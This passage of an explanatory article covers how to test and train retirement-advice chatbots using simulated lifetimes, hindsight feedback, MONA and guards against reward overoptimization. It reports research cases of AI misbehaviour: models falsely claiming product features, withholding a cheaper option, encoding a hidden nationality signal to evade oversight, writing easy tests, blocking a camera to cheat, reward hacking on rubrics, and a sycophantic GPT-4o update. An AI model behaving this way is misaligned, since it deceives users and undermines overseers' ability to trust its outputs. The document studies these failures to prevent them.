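Other research gives all-stock portfolios only partial support. In *The Irrelevance of Target Date Investing*, Clare, Seaton and Smith (2026) also found them better than funds that shift towards bonds, using data from 13 developed countries since 1926. Much of that data probably overlaps with the 39-country data, so the two results are not fully independent. In *Simple Allocation Rules and Optimal Portfolio Choice Over the Lifecycle*, Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues used a more detailed life-cycle model and found that the best equity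 share falls with age, but more slowly than in existing funds. The best share also varies with wealth and with the return people expect from stocks.

An all-stock plan is also unusually hard to stick to. In Anarkulova and colleagues' simulations, couples' worst portfolio decline during their working years averaged 55 percent. With a decline that size, a couple with $500,000 would have to keep from selling as their savings fell to $225,000. The simulations assume that couples never sell, though many real couples might.

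### When a different return reverses the ranking

Return assumptions can also determine how much people should save. Choukhmane and colleagues assume an average stock return of 8.4 percent, which is equivalent to steady growth of roughly 6 percent a year because a loss followed by an equal percentage gain leaves a balance lower than it started. Domestic stocks in the 39-country data grew by about 4.5 percent a year.

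Suppose a saver takes home $50,000 a year and will receive $20,000 a year from Social Security. One chatbot tells her to save $10,000 a year and another $16,000. For simplicity, each year's saving pays for one year of retirement 30 years later. The scores use −1/*c*, with *c* in thousands of dollars, and give work and retirement equal weight.

| | Save $10,000 | Save $16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in work | $40,000 | $34,000 |
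| Retirement spending at 4.5% | $57,500 | $79,900 |
| Score at 4.5% | −0.0424 | **−0.0419** |
| Retirement spending at 6% | $77,400 | $111,900 |
| Score at 6% | **−0.0379** | −0.0383 |

The more demanding advice does better when stocks return 4.5 percent and worse when they return 6 percent, with the ranking changing at about 5.3 percent. Nobody can forecast stock returns over 30 years precisely enough to know whether they will be above or below that level. A developer who tested only one return would get a clear winner and could miss that the ranking depends on the return chosen.

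### Assumptions to vary before trusting a ranking

A 2006 study by Poterba and colleagues found that the ranking of retirement investment strategies was very sensitive to risk aversion, expected returns and wealth held outside the pension, according to a summary by Econ-ARK, an open-source economics project.

Developers can change the discount factor or risk aversion used in scoring by rescoring the same simulated lives, without asking the chatbot for new advice. Changing returns or job risks takes more work, because savers then reach each birthday with different balances and need new advice. Finding the best possible choices for comparison is getting easier. *Practical Finance* (Choi, Liu and Liu, 2025) presents a spreadsheet approximation for choosing an equity share. Across 5,103 sets of assumptions, it lowered savers' welfare by an average of only 0.06 percent compared with the exact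 solution.

Developers should test every chatbot with the same simulated people, messages and random events, then change the assumptions, first one at a time and then several together. If one chatbot stays ahead throughout, they can have some confidence in the ranking. If the order changes under plausible assumptions, they should report where it changes instead of naming a winner.

| Assumption | What to try | Advice that could move up or down |
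|---|---|---|
| Stock and bond returns | Stock returns two points lower, US and international data, separate years and long blocks | High equity shares, high saving rates |
| Patience and risk aversion | Discount factors from 0.97 to 1, *γ* from 2 to 10 | High saving rates, cautious portfolios |
| Follow-through | Full, partial, and stopping after a crash | Ambitious targets, all-stock portfolios |
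| Pay and jobs | Longer unemployment, layoffs that coincide with market falls | Large cash buffers |
| Length of life | Death at 75, survival to 100 | Low withdrawal rates |
| Withdrawals | A fixed amount after inflation, a fixed share of the balance | The 4 percent rule |
| Other money | Employer match, credit card debt, a home, money for heirs | Advice to collect the match or repay debt first |
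| Users' messages | Vague and detailed messages, different groups of users | Chatbots that ask for missing facts |
| Translation into amounts | A second translator, human checks, repeated runs | Advice given as ranges or in general terms |

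## Training a model on simulated consequences

Simulated lifetimes can also help train a chatbot if developers show raters the simulated consequences of each answer before they rate it. A rating given after seeing real or simulated consequences is called hindsight feedback.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *RLHS* to build a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In ordinary RLHF, a rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends. In their method, a real or simulated user first acts on the advice, for example by buying a television. A separate model then generates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed. A person or another language model rates the advice after seeing that result.

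### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let *s* be the true state of the world after the conversation, including facts the user doesn't know. Let *z* be her state of mind, including whatever the chatbot has led her to believe. *EU*(*s*, *z*) is her expected well-being if the world is in state *s* and she acts as a person with state of mind *z* would.

A user who rates advice immediately has to guess *s*. Her rating reflects the foresight value:

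*V*_foresight = E[*EU*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from her own beliefs, *b*(*s* | *z*)

The hindsight value replaces her beliefs with those of the simulator, which depend on the information *w* that developers give it:

*V*_hindsight = E[*EU*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from *P*(*s* | *w*)

The foresight value depends on *z* through both what the user does and what she expects to happen, so a chatbot can raise it by improving her decision or by making her too optimistic. The hindsight value depends on *z* only through what she does, as long as *w* excludes the conversation.

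Suppose a chatbot tells a 25-year-old that saving $3,000 a year is plenty because her fund will earn 9 percent a year after inflation. If she believes this, she expects about $1,014,000 after 40 years and rates the advice highly. A simulator that assumes 5 percent shows her $362,000, whatever the chatbot told her. This removes the reward for exaggerating, even if 5 percent is wrong. But if the simulator takes the 9 percent from the conversation, exaggeration is rewarded again. The chatbot's claim may also still influence ratings, because raters in this method remember the conversation when they see the simulated result.

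Liang and colleagues also calculate how far ahead a rater needs to see. If she sees *N* years of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

*β*^(*N*+1) × (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the discount factor and *r*_max and *r*_min are the best and worst possible well-being in one year. With a *β* of 0.97, five years of consequences leave up to 83 percent of the largest possible difference unseen, and 40 years leave up to 29 percent. The formula assumes that the years never end, so a simulation that runs until the saver's death leaves nothing out.

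### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot had a table of prices and features for three products. The customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 pairs of conversations, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, generated the results and chose the better conversation in each pair, so the training used no human ratings.

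The researchers could calculate each customer's true utility from the table. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would have a utility of 0.77.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains a reward model first, while DPO adjusts the chatbot directly towards the preferred reply in each pair.

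| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings, results generated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings produced nearly perfect satisfaction, but customers would have been better off leaving without buying anything. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the table did not specify its resolution. Hindsight training raised both satisfaction and utility. However, satisfaction ended much lower than with immediate ratings, and utility reached only 0.18, still far from 1. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern for restaurants and courses.

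The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants chose questions for the chatbot from a short list, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
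|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots.

The evidence that the simulated customers behave like real ones is weaker. In each of ten other scenarios, the majority of 30 people preferred the same shop as Llama-3.1-70B. But a model that agreed with the majority only 75 percent of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of matching it in all ten.

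Hindsight training also taught one chatbot to withhold information. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot told him that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The simulation showed only how the product he bought turned out. A retirement chatbot could similarly earn a good rating for a comfortable outcome while hiding a cheaper fund that would have produced a better one.

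### What later work adds

No one seems to have published a repeat of the whole experiment on a current large model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the same shopping data, among other tests, and found that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth. This supports the diagnosis but doesn't test the remedy on new data.

In a related method from *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model projects a chain of events that could follow from an answer, describes how different groups would be affected, and revises the answer. The researchers then train the chatbot to prefer the revised version. On average, its answers won more than 70 percent of comparisons with strong alternatives on safety tests judged by GPT-4o. However, 71.6 percent of the errors the researchers classified in the projected events were causal inconsistencies, and the method gives events only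 rough likelihoods. The order and probability of events matter a great deal for retirement, so a numerical life-cycle model is a better simulator for it than a language model.

### Adapting the method to retirement

Developers could train a retirement chatbot in five steps:

1. Write a saver's profile, including facts she will mention only if asked, such as credit card debt or a plan to change jobs.
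2. Have the chatbot produce two answers to her question.
3. Translate each answer into amounts of money and decide how much of the advice she carries out.
4. Simulate her life many times under each answer, without giving the simulator the conversation.
5. Score the results and train the chatbot towards the better answer.

The simulation should include any event that could change which answer is better. Developers can test this by removing the event and checking whether the ranking of answers changes. For a question about the employer match, the simulation needs job changes, vesting dates and early withdrawals. For a question about spending at 70, it needs nursing care, the death of a spouse and the possibility of living to 100. To train a chatbot on debt, housing or insurance, developers would have to add those topics to the life-cycle model that Choukhmane and colleagues used.

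The number of simulated lifetimes needed depends on how small a difference developers want to detect. Suppose each lifetime's result is expressed as yearly spending, with a standard deviation of $20,000 across lifetimes, and one answer is better by $500 a year. For a standard error of $250 on the difference, developers would need 12,800 separate lifetimes for each answer. If they instead run both answers through the same lifetimes, with the same layoffs and market returns, most of the effect of luck cancels out. With a correlation of 0.99 between the paired results, 128 lifetimes are enough, provided each has its own market history.

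A numerical model can simulate the roughly 2.8 million lifetimes needed to test 11,000 pairs of answers at 128 lifetimes per answer. But if the chatbot also advised every saver each year from age 22 to 89, it would have to write about 190 million replies. Developers can avoid this by testing one answer at a time and using a fixed rule for the saver's later decisions.

### The average or the worst tenth

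Developers also have to choose whether to score an answer by its average result or by its result in the worst tenth of simulated lives. Suppose plan P gives a retiree $40,000 a year in nine lives out of ten and $25,000 in the other. Plan Q gives her $34,000 in nine and $28,000 in the other. A chatbot trained to improve the worst tenth would recommend Q, which gives her $6,000 a year less in most lives and $3,000 more in the bad one.

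With the utility function −1/*c*, P has the better average score, −0.0265 against −0.0300 for Q. P still scores better if risk aversion, *γ*, rises from 2 to 5, but Q scores better at 10. Average utility therefore already allows for caution. Scoring only the worst tenth ignores the other nine-tenths of outcomes, and estimating it takes roughly ten times as many simulated lifetimes. It makes more sense to train on average utility and use the worst tenth as a safety check, for example by rejecting answers that leave an unlucky saver unable to pay for essentials.

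### Forty years on one page

If the target is a formula, the simulator can compute the score, so developers don't need a rater to compare outcomes. People are still useful for checking whether the formula matches what they care about, but to do this they need to be able to review a whole simulated life quickly.

Raters should see how both answers turn out under the same good, middling and bad conditions, because the outcome of a single simulated life depends mostly on luck. One result was enough in the shopping tasks, where the product either had the feature or it didn't.

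Here is a simplified page for a 45-year-old woman who takes home $50,000 a year and will receive $20,000 from Social Security. She saves for 20 years, then spends her savings evenly over the next 20, while they grow only as fast as inflation.

| Yearly spending in today's money | Answer 1: save $5,000 a year | Answer 2: save $10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Age 45 to 64 | $45,000 | $40,000 |
| Age 65 to 84, savings grew 2% a year | $26,100 | $32,100 |
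| Age 65 to 84, savings grew 4.5% a year | $27,800 | $35,700 |
| Age 65 to 84, savings grew 7% a year | $30,200 | $40,500 |

A full version would also state how many out of 100 simulated lives had her running out of savings or having to withdraw money after losing her job. It should include the best plan the developers can find, even if neither answer mentioned it, to show whether the answers withheld a better option.

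Developers should test whether such a page improves judgments. In *Augur* (2026), four language models judged 50 decisions with and without simulated reactions to each one. The overall benefit fell short of a standard set in advance. The simulations helped most when the models could infer least from the decision's title.

### What breaks in the move

In the shopping tasks, the researchers could look up the right answer, so they knew when a satisfied customer had bought the wrong television. For retirement advice, the "true" utility would come from the simulator. A rising score would mean that the chatbot was getting better at advising simulated people, not necessarily real ones.

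Hindsight simulation stops the chatbot from earning better ratings by misleading the rater, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the chatbot and the simulator share. If both use a stock growth rate of 7 percent a year and the actual rate is 4.5 percent, the chatbot will learn to recommend saving too little, and the simulation won't show raters the shortfall.

This is a particular risk when a language model simulates the results of its own advice. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested three models on household tasks in a text-based game. Before choosing an action, each model received a prediction of what each option would lead to. Showing the models real outcomes instead raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while showing them their own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points. Predictions from a stronger model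 raised the weakest model's accuracy by 5 points. Over whole games, one model benefited from its own predictions, but mostly because they restated its existing assessment of each option.

Liang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when the chatbot's own model generated the outcomes, perhaps because checking a product for a required feature needs little outside knowledge. No similar check can establish stock returns over the next 40 years. Developers should therefore take returns, layoffs and death rates from data, and test the finished chatbot in a simulator whose assumptions differ from those of the training simulator.

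Simulated savers may also follow advice more consistently than real ones. If they always comply, the chatbot learns to recommend saving 15 percent of pay, even when recommending 10 percent would do more good because more real users would manage to save that much.

Several studies suggest that language models make this mistake when they simulate people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared simulated responses with those of 59,508 people in a climate experiment. The correlation between believing in the problem and acting on it was 0.11 among real people and between 0.39 and 0.75 among people simulated by one model, depending on the prompt. A simulated saver who agrees that she should save more is likewise more likely to do so than a real saver who agrees.

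Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people in customer service conversations. The simulated users were too cooperative, tended to give all their information at the start and rarely objected to mistakes. Training a retirement chatbot on such users would do little to teach it to ask about debt, because they would usually have mentioned it already.

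Training with more realistic simulated users seems to produce better assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user and another with a model trained on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the first assistant beat the untrained one in 51 percent of comparisons, no better than chance, and the second beat it in 58 percent. Using a larger model to play the user did not help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between real users and 24 simulators, and proposed combining simulators that capture different behaviour.

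Developers may not need role-play to predict financial behaviour. *Bias Cascade* (2026) scored models by how often they got the direction of a behavioural effect right, minus how often they reversed it. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when asked about the effect directly but 0.453 when it simulated the people involved. Pension records are an even better source, showing, for example, how many employees accept an automatic contribution increase and how many withdraw their savings when they leave a job. Developers can build these rates into the simulated saver.

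### Rewarding each step by its long-run merit

Developers could instead reward advice for how sensible an overseer thinks it is, rather than for its simulated outcome. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for systems that act over many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose actions that increase its later rewards as well as its immediate one, so it can learn a sequence of steps that scores well in a way nobody intended.

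Suppose a chatbot advises a woman every year, and its score depends on how close she is to her own savings goal. It could persuade her at 30 to adopt a very low goal and collect good scores for the next 35 years. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the chatbot learns only from the reward for the current step:

reward = *r*_I + *r*_A

Here *r*_I is the immediate reward and *r*_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help in the long run. The high scores at 40 and 50 would no longer reinforce the chatbot's lowering her goal at 30, and the overseer would approve the lower goal only if it seemed good for her.

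Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. Training with MONA led to lower measured scores, but the programs did better on independent tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers had made nationality predict the "correct" decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predict it only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh woman and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, nationality had no noticeable effect on the model's decisions.

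The remaining test was a simple grid game in which a model could cheat by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that a neural network cheated 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues also criticise hindsight feedback directly. In their loan task, the hidden signals returned when approval was based on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from the summary. A retirement chatbot could similarly learn wording that makes a simulated saver, or the model that translates advice into amounts, respond in a way no real person would. Developers can reduce this risk by using fixed rules for savers' behaviour and checking the amounts with a second translation model.

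MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering answer can win the overseer's approval. Liang and colleagues designed their method for this kind of problem. MONA also prevents a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. If planners wrongly believe that everyone should move into bonds with age, a chatbot trained on their approval will recommend it. Farquhar and colleagues suggested MONA mainly for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, and did not advise using it for the systems of the time.

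A good overseer is also hard to automate. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with one that had learned from examples. The model still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer. This was a small pilot with very short training runs, so the model may not have learned enough to cheat or to do the task.

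A life-cycle model could supply much of the approval for advice on saving and investing. It already calculates *V*_*t*+1, the well-being a person can expect from next year onwards. Developers could score advice to a 35-year-old by adding her well-being this year to the expected value of her position at 36, without simulating any of the chatbot's later advice. In the grid game, Farquhar and colleagues likewise calculated approval from a strategy they had chosen in advance.

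The usual calculation of *V* assumes the saver makes the best possible choices from age 36 onwards. That could make a large cash balance look safer than it is for someone likely to spend it. Developers should also calculate *V* using savers' recorded behaviour, and have planners review any advice that scores well under one version and badly under the other.

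## Where optimising a proxy makes advice worse

A measure that predicts retirement outcomes well in past data can still make advice worse when developers train a chatbot to score highly on it. Past data mostly contain ordinary advice, which the measure may rank correctly. But training makes the highest-scoring answers more common, including unusual ones that score well by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that even if a reward model is accurate on average, training can concentrate on answers it scores much too high.

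*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model has three possible answers to a question. It gives two of them 49 percent of the time each, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. It gives the third, whose true quality is 0.4, only 2 percent of the time. The reward score ranks the two common answers correctly but ranks the rare one highest, because of a feature unrelated to quality. A developer who checked the score on a sample of ordinary answers would probably be satisfied with it.

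Training then changes the probability of each answer *z* from *π*_0(*z*) to

*π*(*z*) ∝ *π*_0(*z*) × exp(*r*(*z*)/*λ*)

where *r* is the reward score and *λ* controls how closely the model keeps to its original behaviour. Suppose the bad answer scores at least 0.2 more than either of the others. With a *λ* of 0.1, its share rises from 2 percent to at least 13 percent. With a *λ* of 0.04, it rises to at least 75 percent.

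The same thing happens in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The chatbot kept apologising to get high scores until training broke down.

### The same $3,000 with and without a match

Suppose a household owes $3,000 on a credit card at 22 percent interest and has $3,000 to spare. A chatbot can recommend paying off the card or putting the money into a pension that earns 5 percent. The table excludes tax and assumes any employer match has vested.

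| After one year | No match | 50% match |
|---|---|---|
| Pension, if the money goes there | $3,150 | $4,725 |
| Card debt left unpaid, with interest | $3,660 | $3,660 |
| Result compared with paying off the card | −$510 | +$1,065 |
| Score if the proxy is contributions | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The contribution proxy gives the same score to good and bad advice. It may still have looked reliable in older records, if most people who contributed while in debt did so to collect an employer match.

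Suppose the chatbot advises 1,000 such households, of which 300 can get a match. Those 300 are the easiest to persuade, so they respond first. Contributions rise to $900,000, and the households are $319,500 better off in total. With more training, the chatbot also persuades the other 700. Contributions reach $3 million, but the 700 lose $357,000, leaving all 1,000 households a total of $37,500 worse off than if they had all paid off their cards. This is a surrogate paradox, but a test early in training would have found a real gain.

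### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law, which often occur together.

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score also selects for positive error. Suppose a developer estimates how much each of many plans would benefit a saver, and the true benefits and the errors are normally distributed and vary equally. A plan that scores $2,000 above average has an expected benefit only $1,000 above average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. It is fairly harmless by itself, because the plan with the highest score still has the highest expected benefit.

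Random error does more damage when a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true benefits, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scores. Forecasts of wealth at 65 are vulnerable to this because errors compound. If a simulator uses a 15 percent annual return for a speculative fund that actually earns 5 percent, it will predict that saving $6,000 a year for 40 years produces $10.7 million instead of about $725,000. Advice to put everything into that fund will then score higher than every sensible plan.

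The extremal form occurs when training pushes the proxy outside the range where people observed its link with the goal. Among savers who contribute between 3 and 15 percent of pay, those who contribute more may have better retirements. That pattern is weak evidence about a family that contributes 40 percent and can't pay the rent. The link can also change at a threshold. If an employer matches contributions only up to 6 percent of pay, data on people below that level will exaggerate the benefit of going above it.

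In the causal form, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. People who often check their pension balance may have larger pensions only because people with more money have more reason to look. A chatbot that persuaded everyone to check weekly would not make anyone's pension grow.

Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, found a similar effect in a field experiment on credit cards. They made it harder to see the option of automatically paying only the minimum each month. After six months, the share of cardholders who paid exactly the minimum was 23 percent lower, but card debt had not fallen significantly. Many people had chosen automatic payments only slightly above the minimum. Others had not set up automatic payments, and missed payments increased.

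In the adversarial form, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. If chatbots favour funds with the lowest published yearly fee, a fund company can cut that fee and charge customers for leaving instead. A capable enough model could also manipulate its own reward.

### Five proxies for retirement advice

Each proxy in the table would reward a different kind of bad advice. Developers can look for the early signs before release, in replies to test savers and in simulated results.

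| Proxy | Advice it rewards too much | Who is hurt | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution rate | Saving more, whatever the person owes | People with costly debt and no match, or with no cash for emergencies | Card debt and missed payments rise along with contributions |
| Balance at 65 | Very high saving, risky investments, retiring late | Families who need the money at 40, people who die early, people who sell in a crash | Spending during work falls, and the worst tenth of simulated lives gets worse |
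| Chance of not running out | Tiny withdrawals, never retiring | Retirees who could afford a better life | Savings keep growing at 80 |
| Adherence to the advice | Small changes, or whatever the user already planned | People who need to make a large change | Recommended changes shrink, even for savers who are far behind |
| User satisfaction | Reassurance and agreement | People whose plans won't work | Fewer warnings to test savers whose plans fail in simulation |

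Developers should track debt and missed payments separately, since Beshears and colleagues found that automatic enrolment in Britain raised borrowing but reduced loan defaults.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update was trained with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

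### How the gap grows with training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rises and then falls as a chatbot's proxy score improves. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used one large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the large model scored higher, then optimised a chatbot against these proxies.

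In the simplest method, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. As *n* grows, true reward follows

*R* = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

Here *d* is the distance between the chosen answers and the chatbot's usual ones, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *α* reflects the early benefit of optimising, and *β* the harm from going further. True reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also held for up to 60,000.

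For reinforcement learning, the formula is *R* = *d* × (*α* − *β* × log *d*). *R* falls more slowly under this formula, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

Normally distributed errors can't explain these falls, because with such errors true reward would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Their models were too weak for the adversarial form, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for more capable ones. The experiment leaves out any difference between what raters prefer and what is good for them. For retirement advice, this difference could matter more than the effects they measured, since raters usually can't see how the advice turns out.

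Collecting more ratings helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence the developers allow. If *K* is large enough not to matter, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40 percent. In experiments over that range, a curve of this shape fitted the best true reward very closely, although one based on log *M* did nearly as well. A larger model again supplied the "true" preferences, so the result still needs testing with people.

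Expert rubrics have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a weaker AI judge to mark its answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge mark the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers kept rising, reaching 72 percent. For science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

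A better judge only partly solves this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined criteria that the training judge newly marked as met. With a weak judge, the share of these verdicts that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

Yet even the model trained with the strong judge gave worse answers overall. When the three stronger models compared answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model's answer for 85.8 percent of questions, but without the rubric they chose the original model's answer for 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight went to including something, and less than 9 percent to being correct or leaving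 something out. A retirement chatbot trained this way could learn to mention the employer match, credit card debt, the emergency fund and fees in every reply, but get their order of priority wrong.

Training on a proxy sometimes improves only the proxy. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model was trained on a score for surface features, such as citations and legal vocabulary. That score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but the model's true reward stayed near zero.

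### Minimum conditions

When developers add several proxies into one score, a high score on one can hide a bad result on another. Suppose they score the household with the credit card by its pension contributions minus a year's card interest. Putting $3,000 into the pension scores $3,000 − $660 = $2,340, while paying off the card scores zero. The chatbot will still recommend the pension, even without a match.

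A minimum condition works better here. Developers could reject any advice to make an unmatched contribution while the household owes money at more than 10 percent interest, however well the advice scores otherwise. They should apply this condition to all the test saver's debts, including any she hasn't mentioned. Otherwise, training will reward the chatbot for not asking about debt.

A model can also satisfy a condition without achieving its purpose, like the cardholders who paid slightly more than the minimum. And developers can only write conditions for harms they have thought of. Judging by the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues studied, listing what good advice should contain seems easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong.

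Yang and colleagues tried to make criteria harder to exploit by randomly leaving some out at each training step. In science, leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

### Measures withheld from training

Developers can keep one measure out of the reward and use it only to check the result. For retirement advice, this could be a simulator with different assumptions about returns, or planners' overall judgment of complete replies. It should be a different kind of measure from the reward, as well as a better one. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, stronger judges missed the problem when they used the same rubric as the reward, but found it when they judged without the rubric.

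A withheld measure gradually becomes a target if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a chatbot are equally good, but the withheld measure of their yearly benefit to savers has a random error with a standard deviation of $500. The version that scores best will look about $930 better than average. Developers should therefore reserve a separate set of test savers for a final check.

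The measure is also useless if developers ignore it. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. It now says this was the wrong decision and has promised to block releases over such concerns even when the metrics look good. For retirement advice, developers could agree before training which results will stop a release, such as a rise in the number of test savers told to invest while they carry credit card debt at 22 percent interest.

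### Staying close to a trusted model

Another remedy is to limit how far training can move the chatbot from a version whose advice developers already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why this can work. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* in the situations the trusted model leads to. Then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²))

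with both gains in standard deviations. The term *χ*² measures how much the new model changes the mix of situations and actions. If *χ*² is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.5, the formula guarantees an improvement only when the proxy rises by more than 0.43 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, a rise of 0.22 is enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested such limits in several simulations. In one, a system gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy put too much weight on keeping insulin costs down. The table shows the best true reward achieved with each type of limit, where higher is better.

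| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model, before training | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no limit | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, limit on each action | −73.4 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, limit on the situations reached | −47.6 | −1.15 | same as above |

Limiting each action did not help the diabetes patients, because slightly lower doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. Small differences in retirement advice can also add up. If the trusted chatbot recommends saving 10 percent of a $50,000 salary and the new one recommends 8 percent, the two replies look similar. But after 40 years at a 5 percent annual return, a saver who follows the new chatbot has about $121,000 less. Developers should compare the debts, balances and spending that the two chatbots lead to over simulated lifetimes, as well as the wording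 of their replies.

The researchers could see the true reward when they chose how strict to make each limit. Developers of retirement advice can't, and nobody knows how closely their proxy correlates with well-being over a lifetime. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a way to train a model to do well under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. This method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues', but developers still have to choose the correlation, and the method provides no guarantee in situations that the trusted model never reaches.

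A strict limit on KL divergence from the trusted model also preserves that model's mistakes. If developers started from GPT-5.2, they would need a limit loose enough for the new model to stop telling unemployed people with large savings to halve their spending. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests raising the limit only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data justifies the same small increase.

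### When to stop

Developers can save a copy of the chatbot at regular intervals and return to an earlier one if a withheld measure starts to fall. This can work better than making the reward harder to exploit. In the science experiment by Yang and colleagues, the ordinary model peaked at 67.5 percent, while the model trained with randomly omitted criteria averaged about ten points less than that late in training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early.

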